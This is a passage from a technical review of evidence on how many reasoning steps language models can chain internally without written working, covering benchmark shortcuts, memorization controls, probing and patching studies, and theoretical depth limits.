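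*The NCRI domains*, the guide to Nanda's tasks, includes an expression with 26 operations. Seventeen of them produce a large number, but the expression uses only that number's remainder after division by −4. In Python this remainder is always −3, −2, −1 or 0. The other nine operations therefore narrow the answer to four numbers, −76 to −73, and a model that skips the seventeen and guesses among these four would be right a quarter of the time.

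At least two models scored significantly above the 5% floor on a set of 20 such expressions, which takes only four right answers by Nanda's criterion. If the other expressions are like the printed one, a model that did nine operations on each and guessed the rest would get five right on average. Beating the floor is therefore very weak evidence that a model can complete all 26 operations.

The fitted difficulties suggest the same problem. Leaving guessing aside, a model that solves half of the expressions with 8 to 12 operations should solve 70% of those with 16 and 62% of those with 26. The printed example from the shorter group uses only addition and subtraction apart from one remainder, so it erases much less. But each group contains only 12 to 20 problems, so chance could also explain the difference.

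When a problem has conditional steps, different intermediate values can lead to the same answer. In a printed six-step problem, the starting number 12 becomes 3, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 10. Starting from 8 gives 16 and then the same five values, so a model that got the first step wrong could still give the right answer. The 20 possible starting numbers lead to only eight different answers.

A printed problem with twelve steps leads to only six different answers. Four of the steps cancel in pairs, so eight are enough for every starting number. The running value is at most 10 before each pair, so the first step of the pair doubles it and the second halves it again.

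Invertible operations avoid this. An operation is invertible if different inputs always give different outputs, such as adding 5 or swapping two variables. After a single mistake in a chain of invertible operations, the running value stays wrong to the end. The accuracy expected from guessing is also easy to calculate, because if N starting values are equally likely and the operations keep the value within the same set, N answers are equally likely too. LatentMathBench switched to invertible operations for these reasons.

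Some problems contain lines that don't affect the answer. One of Nanda's tasks lists nine changes to a settings file and asks for a single value. Only three matter. One adds 6 to 54, another renames the result, and a third subtracts 8. The irrelevant lines are a useful control because the model must identify which values the answer depends on. But they should count only toward the number of listed steps, not toward the length of the chain.

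Experimenters can look for a shortcut by writing a program that uses it and scoring that program on the test. In another of Nanda's tasks, the model reads up to 30 statements about distances between markers on a trail and must correct the one that is wrong. In a printed example, five of the 18 statements are enough to find the error, although the task seems to require reconciling all of them. The statements place D 163 m beyond J, H 47 m beyond D, and H 260 m beyond J, but 163 + 47 is only 210. The distances between D, H and E also conflict, because 47 + 450 is 497 and the stated total is 547. Both groups include the distance from D to H, so that is the wrong one, and it should be 97 m.

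A check that looks only for groups of three inconsistent statements solves a growing share of these problems as the number of statements rises. A model's success on longer problems is therefore not evidence that it can carry out longer chains.

### Rearranging the calculation

Addition and subtraction are invertible, but a network can regroup them. Lin and colleagues found that their small transformer, after training on shuffled lines, regrouped them by adding up the printed numbers. This method fails when a line subtracts a variable.

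The training data had 25,000 different calculations for each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step calculation. Each calculation appeared with two sets of variable names. When the training data used only one set, the model couldn't solve the same calculation under new names. Half of the operations were subtractions. After the first line, the variable was equally likely to come before or after the operator, so a quarter of those lines subtracted a variable.

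There is good evidence that the model trained on ordered lines worked step by step. Its accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables. Lin and colleagues also replaced some of its activations with those from a different problem, a method called activation patching. For example, "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" both make d equal to 15. Replacing activations over the first two lines affected the output, but the effect faded from the third line on. When the two problems gave d different values, the effect continued. The model evidently passed on the value of d, not the numbers used to compute it.

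Lin and colleagues tried larger models, pretrained models and more examples, all with shuffled training data. The table shows accuracy on five-step test problems whose lines are in the order of calculation, grouped by how many lines subtract a variable.

| Model trained on shuffled lines | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer GPT-2, from scratch | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
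| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, 500,000 five-step calculations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 47% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that none of these models learned to track variables and calculate step by step. The low scores in the last column fit this, but the other columns show that the pretrained models weren't just adding the numbers with their printed signs. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the models rarely saw problems of that kind. If a quarter of the later lines subtract a variable, only one five-step problem in 256 has four such lines. With the same pretrained GPT-2, increasing the number of five-step calculations from 50,000 to 500,000 raised accuracy on problems with four such lines from 25% to 47%.

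High accuracy in every column wouldn't prove step-by-step calculation either. With a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a and c = 4 − b, the answer is 4 − 3 + 6 + 2 = 9. Each number's sign flips once for every later line that subtracts the running value. A network could count these flips for all the numbers at once and then add the signed numbers, which takes few sequential steps however long the chain is. Subtracted variables are therefore a good test only for the simplest kind of regrouping. Conditional steps make regrouping much harder, because the next operation depends on the current value.

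Large models had the same difficulty with subtracted variables. Lin and colleagues tested them on equations and on word problems with statements such as "S's number of apples equals 6 minus C's number of apples." They kept every intermediate value between 0 and 22 so that no model had to handle numbers wrapping around, and they scored only answers given without written working.

| Three-step problems in words | None | One | Two |
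|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in order | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, reversed | 93% | 33% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in order | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reversed | 91% | 67% | 5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from these results that step-by-step latent reasoning emerges only when the training data follow a fixed pattern, and that models otherwise rely on shortcuts. This is well supported for their small models, whose training data they controlled, but for the large models they infer it from accuracy alone. Subtracting a value the network has just computed may be harder than adding it, even for a model that works through the steps in order. Checking this would require the models' accuracy on two-step problems that end in such a subtraction.

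### Do newer models still depend on this shortcut?

Nobody seems to have published the same test on a model from 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra depends less on adding up the printed numbers. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, it kept a large lead on chains with XOR, where that shortcut would usually give a wrong answer.

But those chains always list their steps in the order of calculation, so Astra may have learned to calculate as it reads and may still struggle when the lines are shuffled. Its perfect score on up to ten lookups in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* doesn't settle this, because lookups involve no arithmetic to regroup.

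An easy, direct test would be to give Astra chains of about ten additions and subtractions, in order and shuffled, with zero to nine subtracted variables. If accuracy stayed level as the number of subtracted variables rose, Astra would not be using the crude shortcut. Adding conditional steps would then make counting sign changes much less useful.

### How much could a model have memorized?

Suppose that operands run from 1 to 9, there are three operators, and the brackets are always in the same places. An expression with n operations has n + 1 operands, so the number of possible expressions is

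9^(n + 1) × 3^n

| Operations | Possible expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 243 |
| 2 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 177,147 |
| 4 | 4,782,969 |
| 6 | about 3.5 billion |
| 8 | about 2.5 trillion |

Each extra operation multiplies the number of possible expressions by 27. A model could easily store the values of all expressions with one or two operations, and training text probably contains most of the one-operation expressions many times. A large model might also have room for the values of all 4.8 million four-operation expressions, but ordinary text is unlikely to contain most of them, so someone would have to generate them as training data. A complete list of eight-operation expressions would contain more than 40 trillion symbols even without brackets, so a model can't have memorized more than a tiny part of it.

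A network that correctly solves new chains could still have memorized parts of them. If the running value has 200 possibilities and each step has 27 possible operations, there are 200 × 27 × 27 = 145,800 combinations of a starting value and two operations. A network that had stored all of these results could do two operations in one lookup, so it would solve new eight-step problems in four sequential steps instead of the eight the experimenter had counted.

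Larger operands make this much less practical. With numbers from −99 to 99 and five operators, there are about 198,000 expressions with one operation and 197 million with two. But larger operands also make the single operations harder. An experimenter can correct for this by testing the model several times on each operation separately and scoring only the chains whose operations it reliably gets right. For (−35 × 23) // 30, this means asking for −35 × 23 and for −805 // 30. None of the main counts seem to use this filter.

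Lin and colleagues could remove memorized parts from their test because they had generated the training data. If "f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f" occurred in training, they excluded "a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5" from the test, regardless of variable names. Only the first step of a test problem could also appear in training. This prevents the model from recalling a running value, but it might still have learned how to combine two operations from the middle of a chain. Outsiders can't apply such a filter to frontier models.

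Test designers can invent new rules instead. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the meaning of familiar arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 is 1,230. It can also swap two digits. If 1 and 2 trade places, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping back gives 133. This is also the ordinary answer, so this problem can't distinguish calculation from memory. The problem 11 + 1 can, because its answer is 14 under the new rule and 12 under the ordinary one. However, swapping the digits before adding and again afterward gives the model extra steps, so a lower score may reflect those steps rather than a lack of memorized sums.

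A random function table in the prompt has neither problem. GPT-3.5 couldn't have known the values in its lookup task from training, because each prompt gave different ones. The function is also invertible if no two inputs share an output. But the network has to search the table at every step. *The NCRI domains* describes a version in which ingredients change a potion's color, with 30 rules for ten colors. It treats this mainly as a test of searching a large table, not of depth, because the generator never repeats a color within a chain and so can't produce long chains.

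Whole test questions may also have been in the training data. Ward, Gould and Woodruff acknowledge in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that some questions in the benchmarks behind GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon test recall of facts. They think the result still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly. They keep the datasets private so that future models don't train on them, but some of the underlying tests, including GSM1k, are public.

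Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the mathematics problems used to test it, but no longer strongly suspected this after Astra also did well on new questions Subramani had made up. New questions rule out a memorized answer to the exact question, but they can still contain familiar combinations of facts. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some of the new questions but thinks this is unlikely for most.

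### What is a single operation inside the network?

Calculating and remembering are less distinct than these controls suggest. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open-weight models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used a large collection of rough rules, each of which made certain answers a little more likely, rather than a general procedure like the one children learn or a stored answer for every sum.

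In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward network) responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. In a problem whose answer was 158, each neuron whose rule fitted the problem slightly raised that number's score, and together they made it the model's answer. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule.

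The researchers also disabled all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model didn't fail completely, because several rules supported each answer. When it made mistakes, it usually had plenty of applicable rules, but their combined support for the right answer was a little weaker.

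This work covers only single operations, so its implications for chains are uncertain. The rules for one subtraction were spread over the second half of Llama3-8B's 32 layers. If a chain used them in the same way, few layers would remain for the next operation after the first result was complete. That would fit the results for nested function calls, where most open-weight models reached a depth of only one at 80% accuracy. Models that handle several operations must either produce usable results earlier or work without complete intermediate results.

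A network could reach the right answer without computing the exact intermediate results by following several partial chains. Take (226 − 68) × 2 + 7. If the network estimates only that the difference is between 155 and 160, the answer must be between 317 and 327. If it separately tracks the last digit, it gets 8, then 6, then 3. The only number in the range that ends in 3 is 323, the correct answer, and the network can find it without computing 158. This method still takes three dependent steps, so the count remains a meaningful measure of depth, but the steps are not the subtraction, multiplication and addition that the experimenter had in mind.

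### Changing the first number

Experimenters can check this without access to the model's internals by changing only the first number in a problem the model got right and asking it again. For the chain "add 5, double, subtract 9", starting from 7 gives 15 and starting from 8 gives 17. A model that guessed 15, remembered it, or used only the last few lines will probably miss the 17. If a guess is right 5% of the time, two independent guesses will both be right only about once in 400 attempts.

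Changing the other numbers one at a time extends the check to the rest of the chain. If the model's answer never changes when the number in the fourth line does, the model isn't using that line. The test requires either invertible operations or values chosen so that the correct answer changes. For example, in Nanda's six-step problem, a correct model would answer 10 for both 8 and 12.

A model that regroups the operations will pass this check, because the same chain simplifies to 2x + 1, which gives 15 and 17 as well. The check therefore works best on operations that are hard to regroup, such as a different random function at each step.

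None of the published counts for frontier models seem to include such pairs. Subramani's questions about Belgrade's airport are similar, but they vary the length of the chain and keep the answer the same. Astra's accuracy fell as the descriptions got longer, so it probably wasn't just recognizing the question and recalling a fixed answer. Replacing Belgrade with another city would test whether Astra follows the chain from its starting point.

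### Which tests used which controls

| Test | What the design largely rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, lookups in a random function | recalled values, erased history | a higher guessing floor on short lists |
| GPT-3.5, rock piles | plain sums | regrouping into a formula, recalled products of small numbers |
| Nested function calls, open-weight models | effects of prompt length | plain sums, guessing (a floor of 17% at depth eight) |
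| Mixed expressions, numbers from −99 to 99 | recalled results for two operations | erased history, branches computed in parallel |
| Lin and colleagues, small models | recalled running values, sums with printed signs | counting sign changes |
| Lin and colleagues, large models | sums with printed signs | unknown training data, trouble with single subtractions |
| LatentMathBench, swaps and XOR | erased history | clues from odd and even numbers, recalled small sums |
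| GSM1k | memorized answers, while the test was private | training on the test, now that it is public |
| Subramani's questions | memorized answers | skipped steps, familiar combinations of facts |
| Nanda's conditional steps | plain sums, uncorrected guessing | different histories that lead to the same answer |

These tests have different weaknesses, so shortcuts or memorization are less likely to explain good results on several of them. Astra is far ahead of earlier OpenAI models on both the XOR chains and Subramani's questions. It could not identify a physicist from whether numbers are odd or even, or solve XOR chains by recalling familiar combinations of facts.

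## Do a model's activations show the intermediate results?

The activations of open-weight models sometimes show intermediate results. When a question requires two facts, researchers have found the first fact in the activations, even though the model didn't write it out, and shown that the answer depends on it. In short arithmetic problems, the evidence mostly suggests that models combine the numbers late, at the last position, without first storing a partial result at an earlier position.

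Researchers have to examine a model's activations to tell whether it computes every value in a chain, because a network that merges the chain into one rule gives the same answers. Outsiders can't see the activations of Astra or Claude, so the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can download or that the experimenters trained themselves.

### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier that reads a value from the activations. The experimenter runs thousands of problems through the model, saves the vector h from one column and one layer, and trains the probe to name an intermediate value that the experimenter already knows. A linear probe scores every possible digit and picks the highest score:

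value = argmax(W h + b)

The probe learns W and b. A related method, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes the model's own final step, which turns the top layer's vector into a score for each token, and applies it to a vector from a lower layer.

A probe can score highly even when the model hasn't computed the intermediate result, because the probe can do the arithmetic itself. For example, it can get 5 from a vector that contains only copies of 3 and 2. It can also approximate products. If b and c are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, the formula 5b + 5c − 25 accounts for 88% of the variation in b × c. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) notes that in a problem of the form a + b − c, a probe may find a + b only because the network already has the answer and a copy of c, which sum to a + b.

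A probe can also score low when the activations do contain the value. Merin compared prompts that were identical except for one digit, and could identify that digit from the activations at the last token 79% to 96% of the time. An ordinary probe, applied to one prompt at a time, was right at most 52% of the time after training on about 45,000 questions. The digit was present, but its effect on the vector was small compared with everything else.

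Patching, which Lin and colleagues used on their small transformer, tests whether the network uses the information in a vector. The experimenter copies activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the answer changes to match the copied activations, it depends on something in them. But a whole vector carries a lot of information, so the experimenter still has to work out which part changed the answer.

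### Assignment problems, with and without written steps

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used both methods on assignment problems with single-digit values at five levels of difficulty. The table shows the highest probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B across all positions and layers, first while the model read the problem and then while it wrote out its steps.

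| Problem | Value | Operations needed | While reading | While writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 36% | 100% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | A | 1 | 49% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22% | 95% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 18% | 97% |
| The same, plus an unneeded C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 48% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17% | 100% |
| | C | 1 | 44% | 24% |
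| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18% | 100% |

Before the model wrote anything, the probes could reliably read only a value that the problem stated directly. Scores near 18% are probably not evidence that a probe read the value. On the third problem, five of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested have exactly the same score for A, 17.8%, which is presumably what a probe gets by always predicting the most common digit.

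Kudo and colleagues found similar results with patching, replacing the activations over one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing activations over the steps the model had written often changed the final answer, while replacing those over the original problem had little effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", that digit depended on the "B = 5" it had just written, not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model evidently copied the result from its own text instead of computing it again.

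We can infer little about direct answers from these results, because the prompt included worked examples with written steps, so the model didn't have to calculate anything early. When Kudo and colleagues asked for the answer alone on the third problem, Qwen2.5-7B got 78% right, and the probes predicted B with up to 69% accuracy before the answer. No probe reached the 90% that the researchers required, but that threshold is too strict here, because a probe for the correct A could hardly reach 90% in a model that gets A wrong 22% of the time.

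Merin repeated the experiment on the same model and found that some of the values a probe can read don't affect the answer. At the end of the question, a probe could read B with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% from always guessing the most common value, but replacing the entire activation vector at that position never changed the answer.

Merin then tested whether the model works out B as it reads and carries the result forward. Take these two problems, which have the same answer:

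```
A = 1 + B,  B = 3 + 2      B = 5,  A = 6
A = 2 + B,  B = 2 + 2      B = 4,  A = 6
```

If the first run received only B = 4 from the second, it should answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between B's equation and the position just before the answer, in every layer. The answer changed as predicted in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations over the differing number in B's equation produced the predicted change in 88% to 90% of pairs. The answer position apparently gets the original numbers directly, and those numbers stop affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28.

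There may still be a weak carry of some kind. In pairs with different answers, replacing the same five positions gave the other problem's answer 8% of the time, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. The model could also have memorized the problems, since Merin's limits on the digits allow at most 800 different combinations of numbers and signs.

### Longer chains

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) tested two models on problems with three to five steps, such as "E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1". One was Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu simply told to answer directly. The other was a Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had trained by removing the written steps in stages.

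| Steps | Qwen 72B, in order | Qwen 72B, reversed | Mistral 7B, in order | Mistral 7B, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Yu probed both models at the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, each value appeared in later layers than the one before, and on five-step problems the fourth and fifth values had not appeared by the final layer. In Qwen, the probes could read the first value and the answer but hardly any of the values in between. Mistral was much worse at the task even though its intermediate values were easier to read, with a 50% length of about 3.6 steps compared with more than five for Qwen.

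Yu suspects that Qwen guesses the answer from experience. Qwen could also be adding up the printed numbers, the shortcut that Lin and colleagues found, since no line in these problems subtracts a variable. But a plain sum shouldn't depend on the order of the lines, and reversing them cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems from 65% to 15%. Qwen probably does some of the calculation while processing the earlier lines, which Yu didn't probe.

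The reversal is also better evidence about line order than Lin and colleagues' three-step tests, which showed only a small effect on large models. The effect on Qwen is also small at three steps, but it is very large at five.

### A number passed from line to line

Activations show the intermediate results much more clearly when a model follows references. Wu and colleagues studied the 12-layer transformer they had trained to follow one to four hops among 16 assignments. They changed the number at the start of a chain, then patched activations from the changed run into the original one, position by position.

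In a program containing "b = 8, q = b, z = q" and asking for z, the 8 moves from the first of these lines to the b in the second, then to the q in the third, and finally to the question. Attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part, move it. Heads in layers 6 and 7 handle the first hop, and heads in layers 7 to 9 handle the next two. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops.

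The model learned this method late in training. In the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% right. It began to follow references in general only after about 14,000 steps, and accuracy then rose from 56% to above 99%. The older first-line shortcut is still visible in the finished model, where the earliest layers often copy a number from the first line to the last column without passing it along the chain.

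The evidence is less clear for long chains. In four-hop programs, patching could trace the number only through the second link. The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, more than it has layers, so it can't have moved the number by just one hop per layer. It may have learned to combine hops. But if these programs still had 16 lines, nearly every line belonged to the chain, so the model had few wrong numbers to choose from.

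Probes alone would have been misleading about this model. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the current value of every variable at the end of each line, and the best one got only 31% of the assigned values right. The network doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables in any one place. But on the right-hand side of the lines in the chain, ten directions in the activation vector encode the number, and swapping only those directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time.

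### Arithmetic at the last token

Models handle bare sums differently. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 and removed as much of the network's activity as they could without lowering its accuracy.

In the first 15 of a model's 32 layers, researchers replaced the vector at each token position with an average over many prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at the 20 could still represent "20, in the middle of a three-number problem", but it contained no information about the 42. In the next two layers, only the last position could receive information from the others, and after that it had to compute the answer without any further information from them.

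The stripped-down network still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model got right, and 94% of the A + B − C problems. No earlier column in it could have computed A + B, so the model doesn't need to store that result along the way. The full model probably works much the same way. Its accuracy fell sharply when Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last column from reading the others in layer 15 alone. The correct answer became readable with the logit lens around layer 24, fewer than ten layers after the numbers reached the last column.

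The last column may add all three numbers at once, so this doesn't show two operations in a row. None of the three-number problems included multiplication. The account also fails when the same sums are written as a word problem or a short Python program. On those prompts, the stripped-down network got at most 2% right, while the full model got at least 99%. Columns evidently need to exchange information earlier even for a one-step word problem.

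Some evidence suggests that models work in separate steps when an expression mixes operations. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3 and looked for the intermediate result, 9, before the answer, 11. In 64% of the 4,401 expressions that the model got right, the intermediate result was the logit lens's top token somewhere in layers 16 to 27. But the researchers didn't patch these values, so we can't tell whether the model used them. Some matches may also be accidental, since multiplying by 1 gives a number that is already in the expression.

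### Chained steps or one merged procedure?

The best evidence for chaining in ordinary language models comes from questions about facts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, they could decode the unwritten first result (John Lennon) from the model's vector at "Imagine", usually in the early layers. The final answer (Yoko Ono) appeared at the last token in later layers.

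They also took questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts, and copied a vector from a late layer back to an earlier one. This corrected up to 66% of them, though the figure is inflated by counting a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The result still suggests that the model could often do the second lookup, but produced the first result only after the layers that do that lookup.

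Merin confirmed that a model uses an intermediate result found in its activations. Qwen2.5-7B was given a city and had to name the capital of its country. At the city's name, Merin replaced only the part of the activation vector that encodes the country with that of another country. The model then named the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. The country was also readable at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing it there had no effect, so the model was not using it there.

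Merin also trained five small transformers on a task designed to require an intermediate result. The model had to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed random table, and add a third number. In all five, the combined value was present eight tokens before the answer, and the answer depended on it.

Whether models pass on intermediate results therefore seems to depend on the task. They do so when the next step is a lookup, because there is usually no easy way to merge two lookups into one. Sums are easy to merge, so models seem to collect the numbers and combine them in one place. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), likewise describes a layered process that models often bypass with shortcuts. The question is still unsettled for mixed arithmetic, because nobody has shown that the intermediate values in a bare expression affect the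 answer.

Claude Opus 4.5's 5.2 operations on mixed arithmetic therefore describe the size of problem it can solve, and the network may take fewer steps. Astra's ten lookups are more likely to be sequential steps, although it could still have combined some of them. Astra's results on the XOR version of LatentMathBench are probably closer to a count of steps than any result on plain addition, because XOR mixed with addition is hard to merge.

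## What sets the limit on the length of a latent chain?

For the chains measured so far, training seems to set the limit more often than the number of layers does. Small networks need a few layers to do a few steps. Beyond that, their chains have grown longer with more training examples, or with the same examples in a better order, but rarely with more layers. The number of layers does impose a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is for large models. The ceilings researchers can calculate are far too high to explain why a model fails after five operations.

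### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A ball is hidden under one of five cups. Each step rearranges the cups in one of a few fixed ways, and the task is to say where the ball is after k steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem of this form to explain what complexity theory implies for transformers.

In one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute. Each gate in this circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the problems that such circuits solve form the class TC⁰. Tracking the ball is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to track the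 ball for every k.

Most theorists believe that they differ, but this was unproved when Yao and colleagues wrote in 2025, and nobody seems to have settled it since. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about planning that also depends on an unproved conjecture. If some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time have no shallow circuits, then planning in a world where actions have partly random results is one of them. A network of limited depth would then struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

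These results concern problems that grow without limit. They imply that a given network must fail at some length, but that length could be ten steps or ten million.

Yao and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't rest on any conjecture. For questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with k relations in a row, a transformer needs at least

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

layers, where p is the number of bits in each number, d is the length of the vectors and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof measures how much information can reach the end of the prompt. The columns over the relations come before "Jennifer" and can't use the name, so the last few columns have to receive a description of the whole chain of relations through attention. For some sets of relations, chains of length k produce at least (3/2)^k different mappings from people to people,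 and a description of one of them takes more than k/2 bits. Each attention head can deliver only p × d bits to a column.

The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect which columns a head attends to. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but couldn't prove the result without it.

The bound is also extremely weak for networks of realistic size. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768. With 16-bit numbers, 8 × p × d × H is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million hops.

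### Joining links in pairs

A network can solve the cup problem without a separate layer for every step, because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. It can combine the steps in pairs, as it can with a long sum or a chain of references.

For references, if jump₁(v) is whatever v copies, the network can compute

jump₂(v) = jump₁(jump₁(v))

jump₄(v) = jump₂(jump₂(v))

and so on, so k links take about log₂ k rounds.

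Attention is well suited to joining assignments. The column over an assignment such as "d = c" can hold both names, and an attention head can then find the column for c's assignment and copy what c refers to. Every column can do this in the same layer. Columns receive information only from earlier columns, so the join has to happen at the later of the two assignments.

The theoretical maximum length of a chain therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each join took five layers, a 60-layer network could in principle follow 2¹² = 4,096 links.

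The method takes a lot of capacity when a joined step is harder to describe than a single one. Two joined references are still one reference. But if each step irregularly changes a running value between 1 and 20, the joined step is a table with 20 entries. For facts about people, the table would need an entry for every person. The method is therefore most plausible for references, and the 12-layer transformer that Wu and colleagues trained followed references through as many as 13 hops. Nobody seems to have shown that a frontier model joins steps this way.

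### A ceiling of 11,662 steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit for actual models. They treat the network as a circuit in which each elementary step adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between readable tokens in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network.

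Even a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output takes nine elementary steps. The first hidden layer takes two, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four because it also has to add four numbers in pairs, which takes two steps. The output takes three.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the upper bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

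for a text of T tokens. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of a text adds only 20 steps, so nearly all of the depth comes from the layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 of them, or almost 190 elementary steps per layer.

This figure can't predict how many additions or lookups the model will chain, mainly because an elementary step is so small. A single subtraction such as 226 − 68 used neurons throughout the second half of Llama3-8B's layers, which is thousands of elementary steps by this count. The figure is also only an upper bound. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one circuit they can write down. Their automatic calculator, which misses some simplifications, gives 14,856 for the same model. The bound depends only on the architecture, so it is the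 same for a trained Gemma and for one with random weights that can't add.

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. Leaving out logarithms, it grows as follows:

| Design | Depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | number of layers |
| Network that also passes a hidden state from token to token | layers plus tokens |
| Transformer that feeds its last vector back in instead of a written token | layers times hidden "thoughts" |
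| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit from layers or text length |

An ordinary transformer is the only design in the table whose hidden depth hardly changes with the length of the text.

### More layers or deeper training examples?

Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the nested function-call test, directly compared the effects of layers and training. They trained small transformers on nested plans written as brackets of eight types. The plan "( a ( b ) b ) a", for example, opens a subgoal of type a, opens and closes one of type b inside it, and then closes the first. Every plan had 48 subgoals, and the network had to give the correct type at all 48 closing brackets.

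Four networks had 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. A fifth had two layers but was wider, to match the 12-layer network's number of parameters. Each network was trained three times for each combination of two position encodings and four training depths, which made 120 runs.

| Deepest plans in training | Deepest plans solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

These ranges cover the 114 runs that learned to solve plans as deep as those in training. The other six runs all used the wide two-layer network. Among the 114, solvable depth had no systematic relation to the number of layers. This counts against the assumption in the same paper's theory that more layers let a network resolve deeper nesting.

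The result is weaker evidence about latent chains than it looks, because the nesting depth of a plan is probably not its dependent depth. Two-layer networks solved plans nested nine levels deep, though they could hardly have carried out nine steps in sequence. They could have counted the open brackets at each position, which is a simple sum, and then looked back for the latest opening bracket at the right level. This takes about two layers at any nesting depth.

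The experiment shows that a network can fail on plans just deeper than its training examples even when it has enough layers to solve them. When a program split these plans into pieces no deeper than the training plans, the same networks solved an average of at least 98.7% of these plans, compared with at most 4% in one call.

### The cost of one more hop

Yao and colleagues' experiments are a better test because each step depends on the previous result. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor", and trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on all the individual facts. They also trained it on some questions that combine two, three or four facts, and tested it on combinations it had not seen.

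The network learned to answer all three kinds of question, but the number of examples it needed rose steeply. The table shows the smallest tested training set that gave more than 80% accuracy. The last column is for a curriculum that starts with two-hop questions and adds longer ones in stages.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
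| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

With a million four-hop questions, the network got only 6% right. With two million it got 100%.

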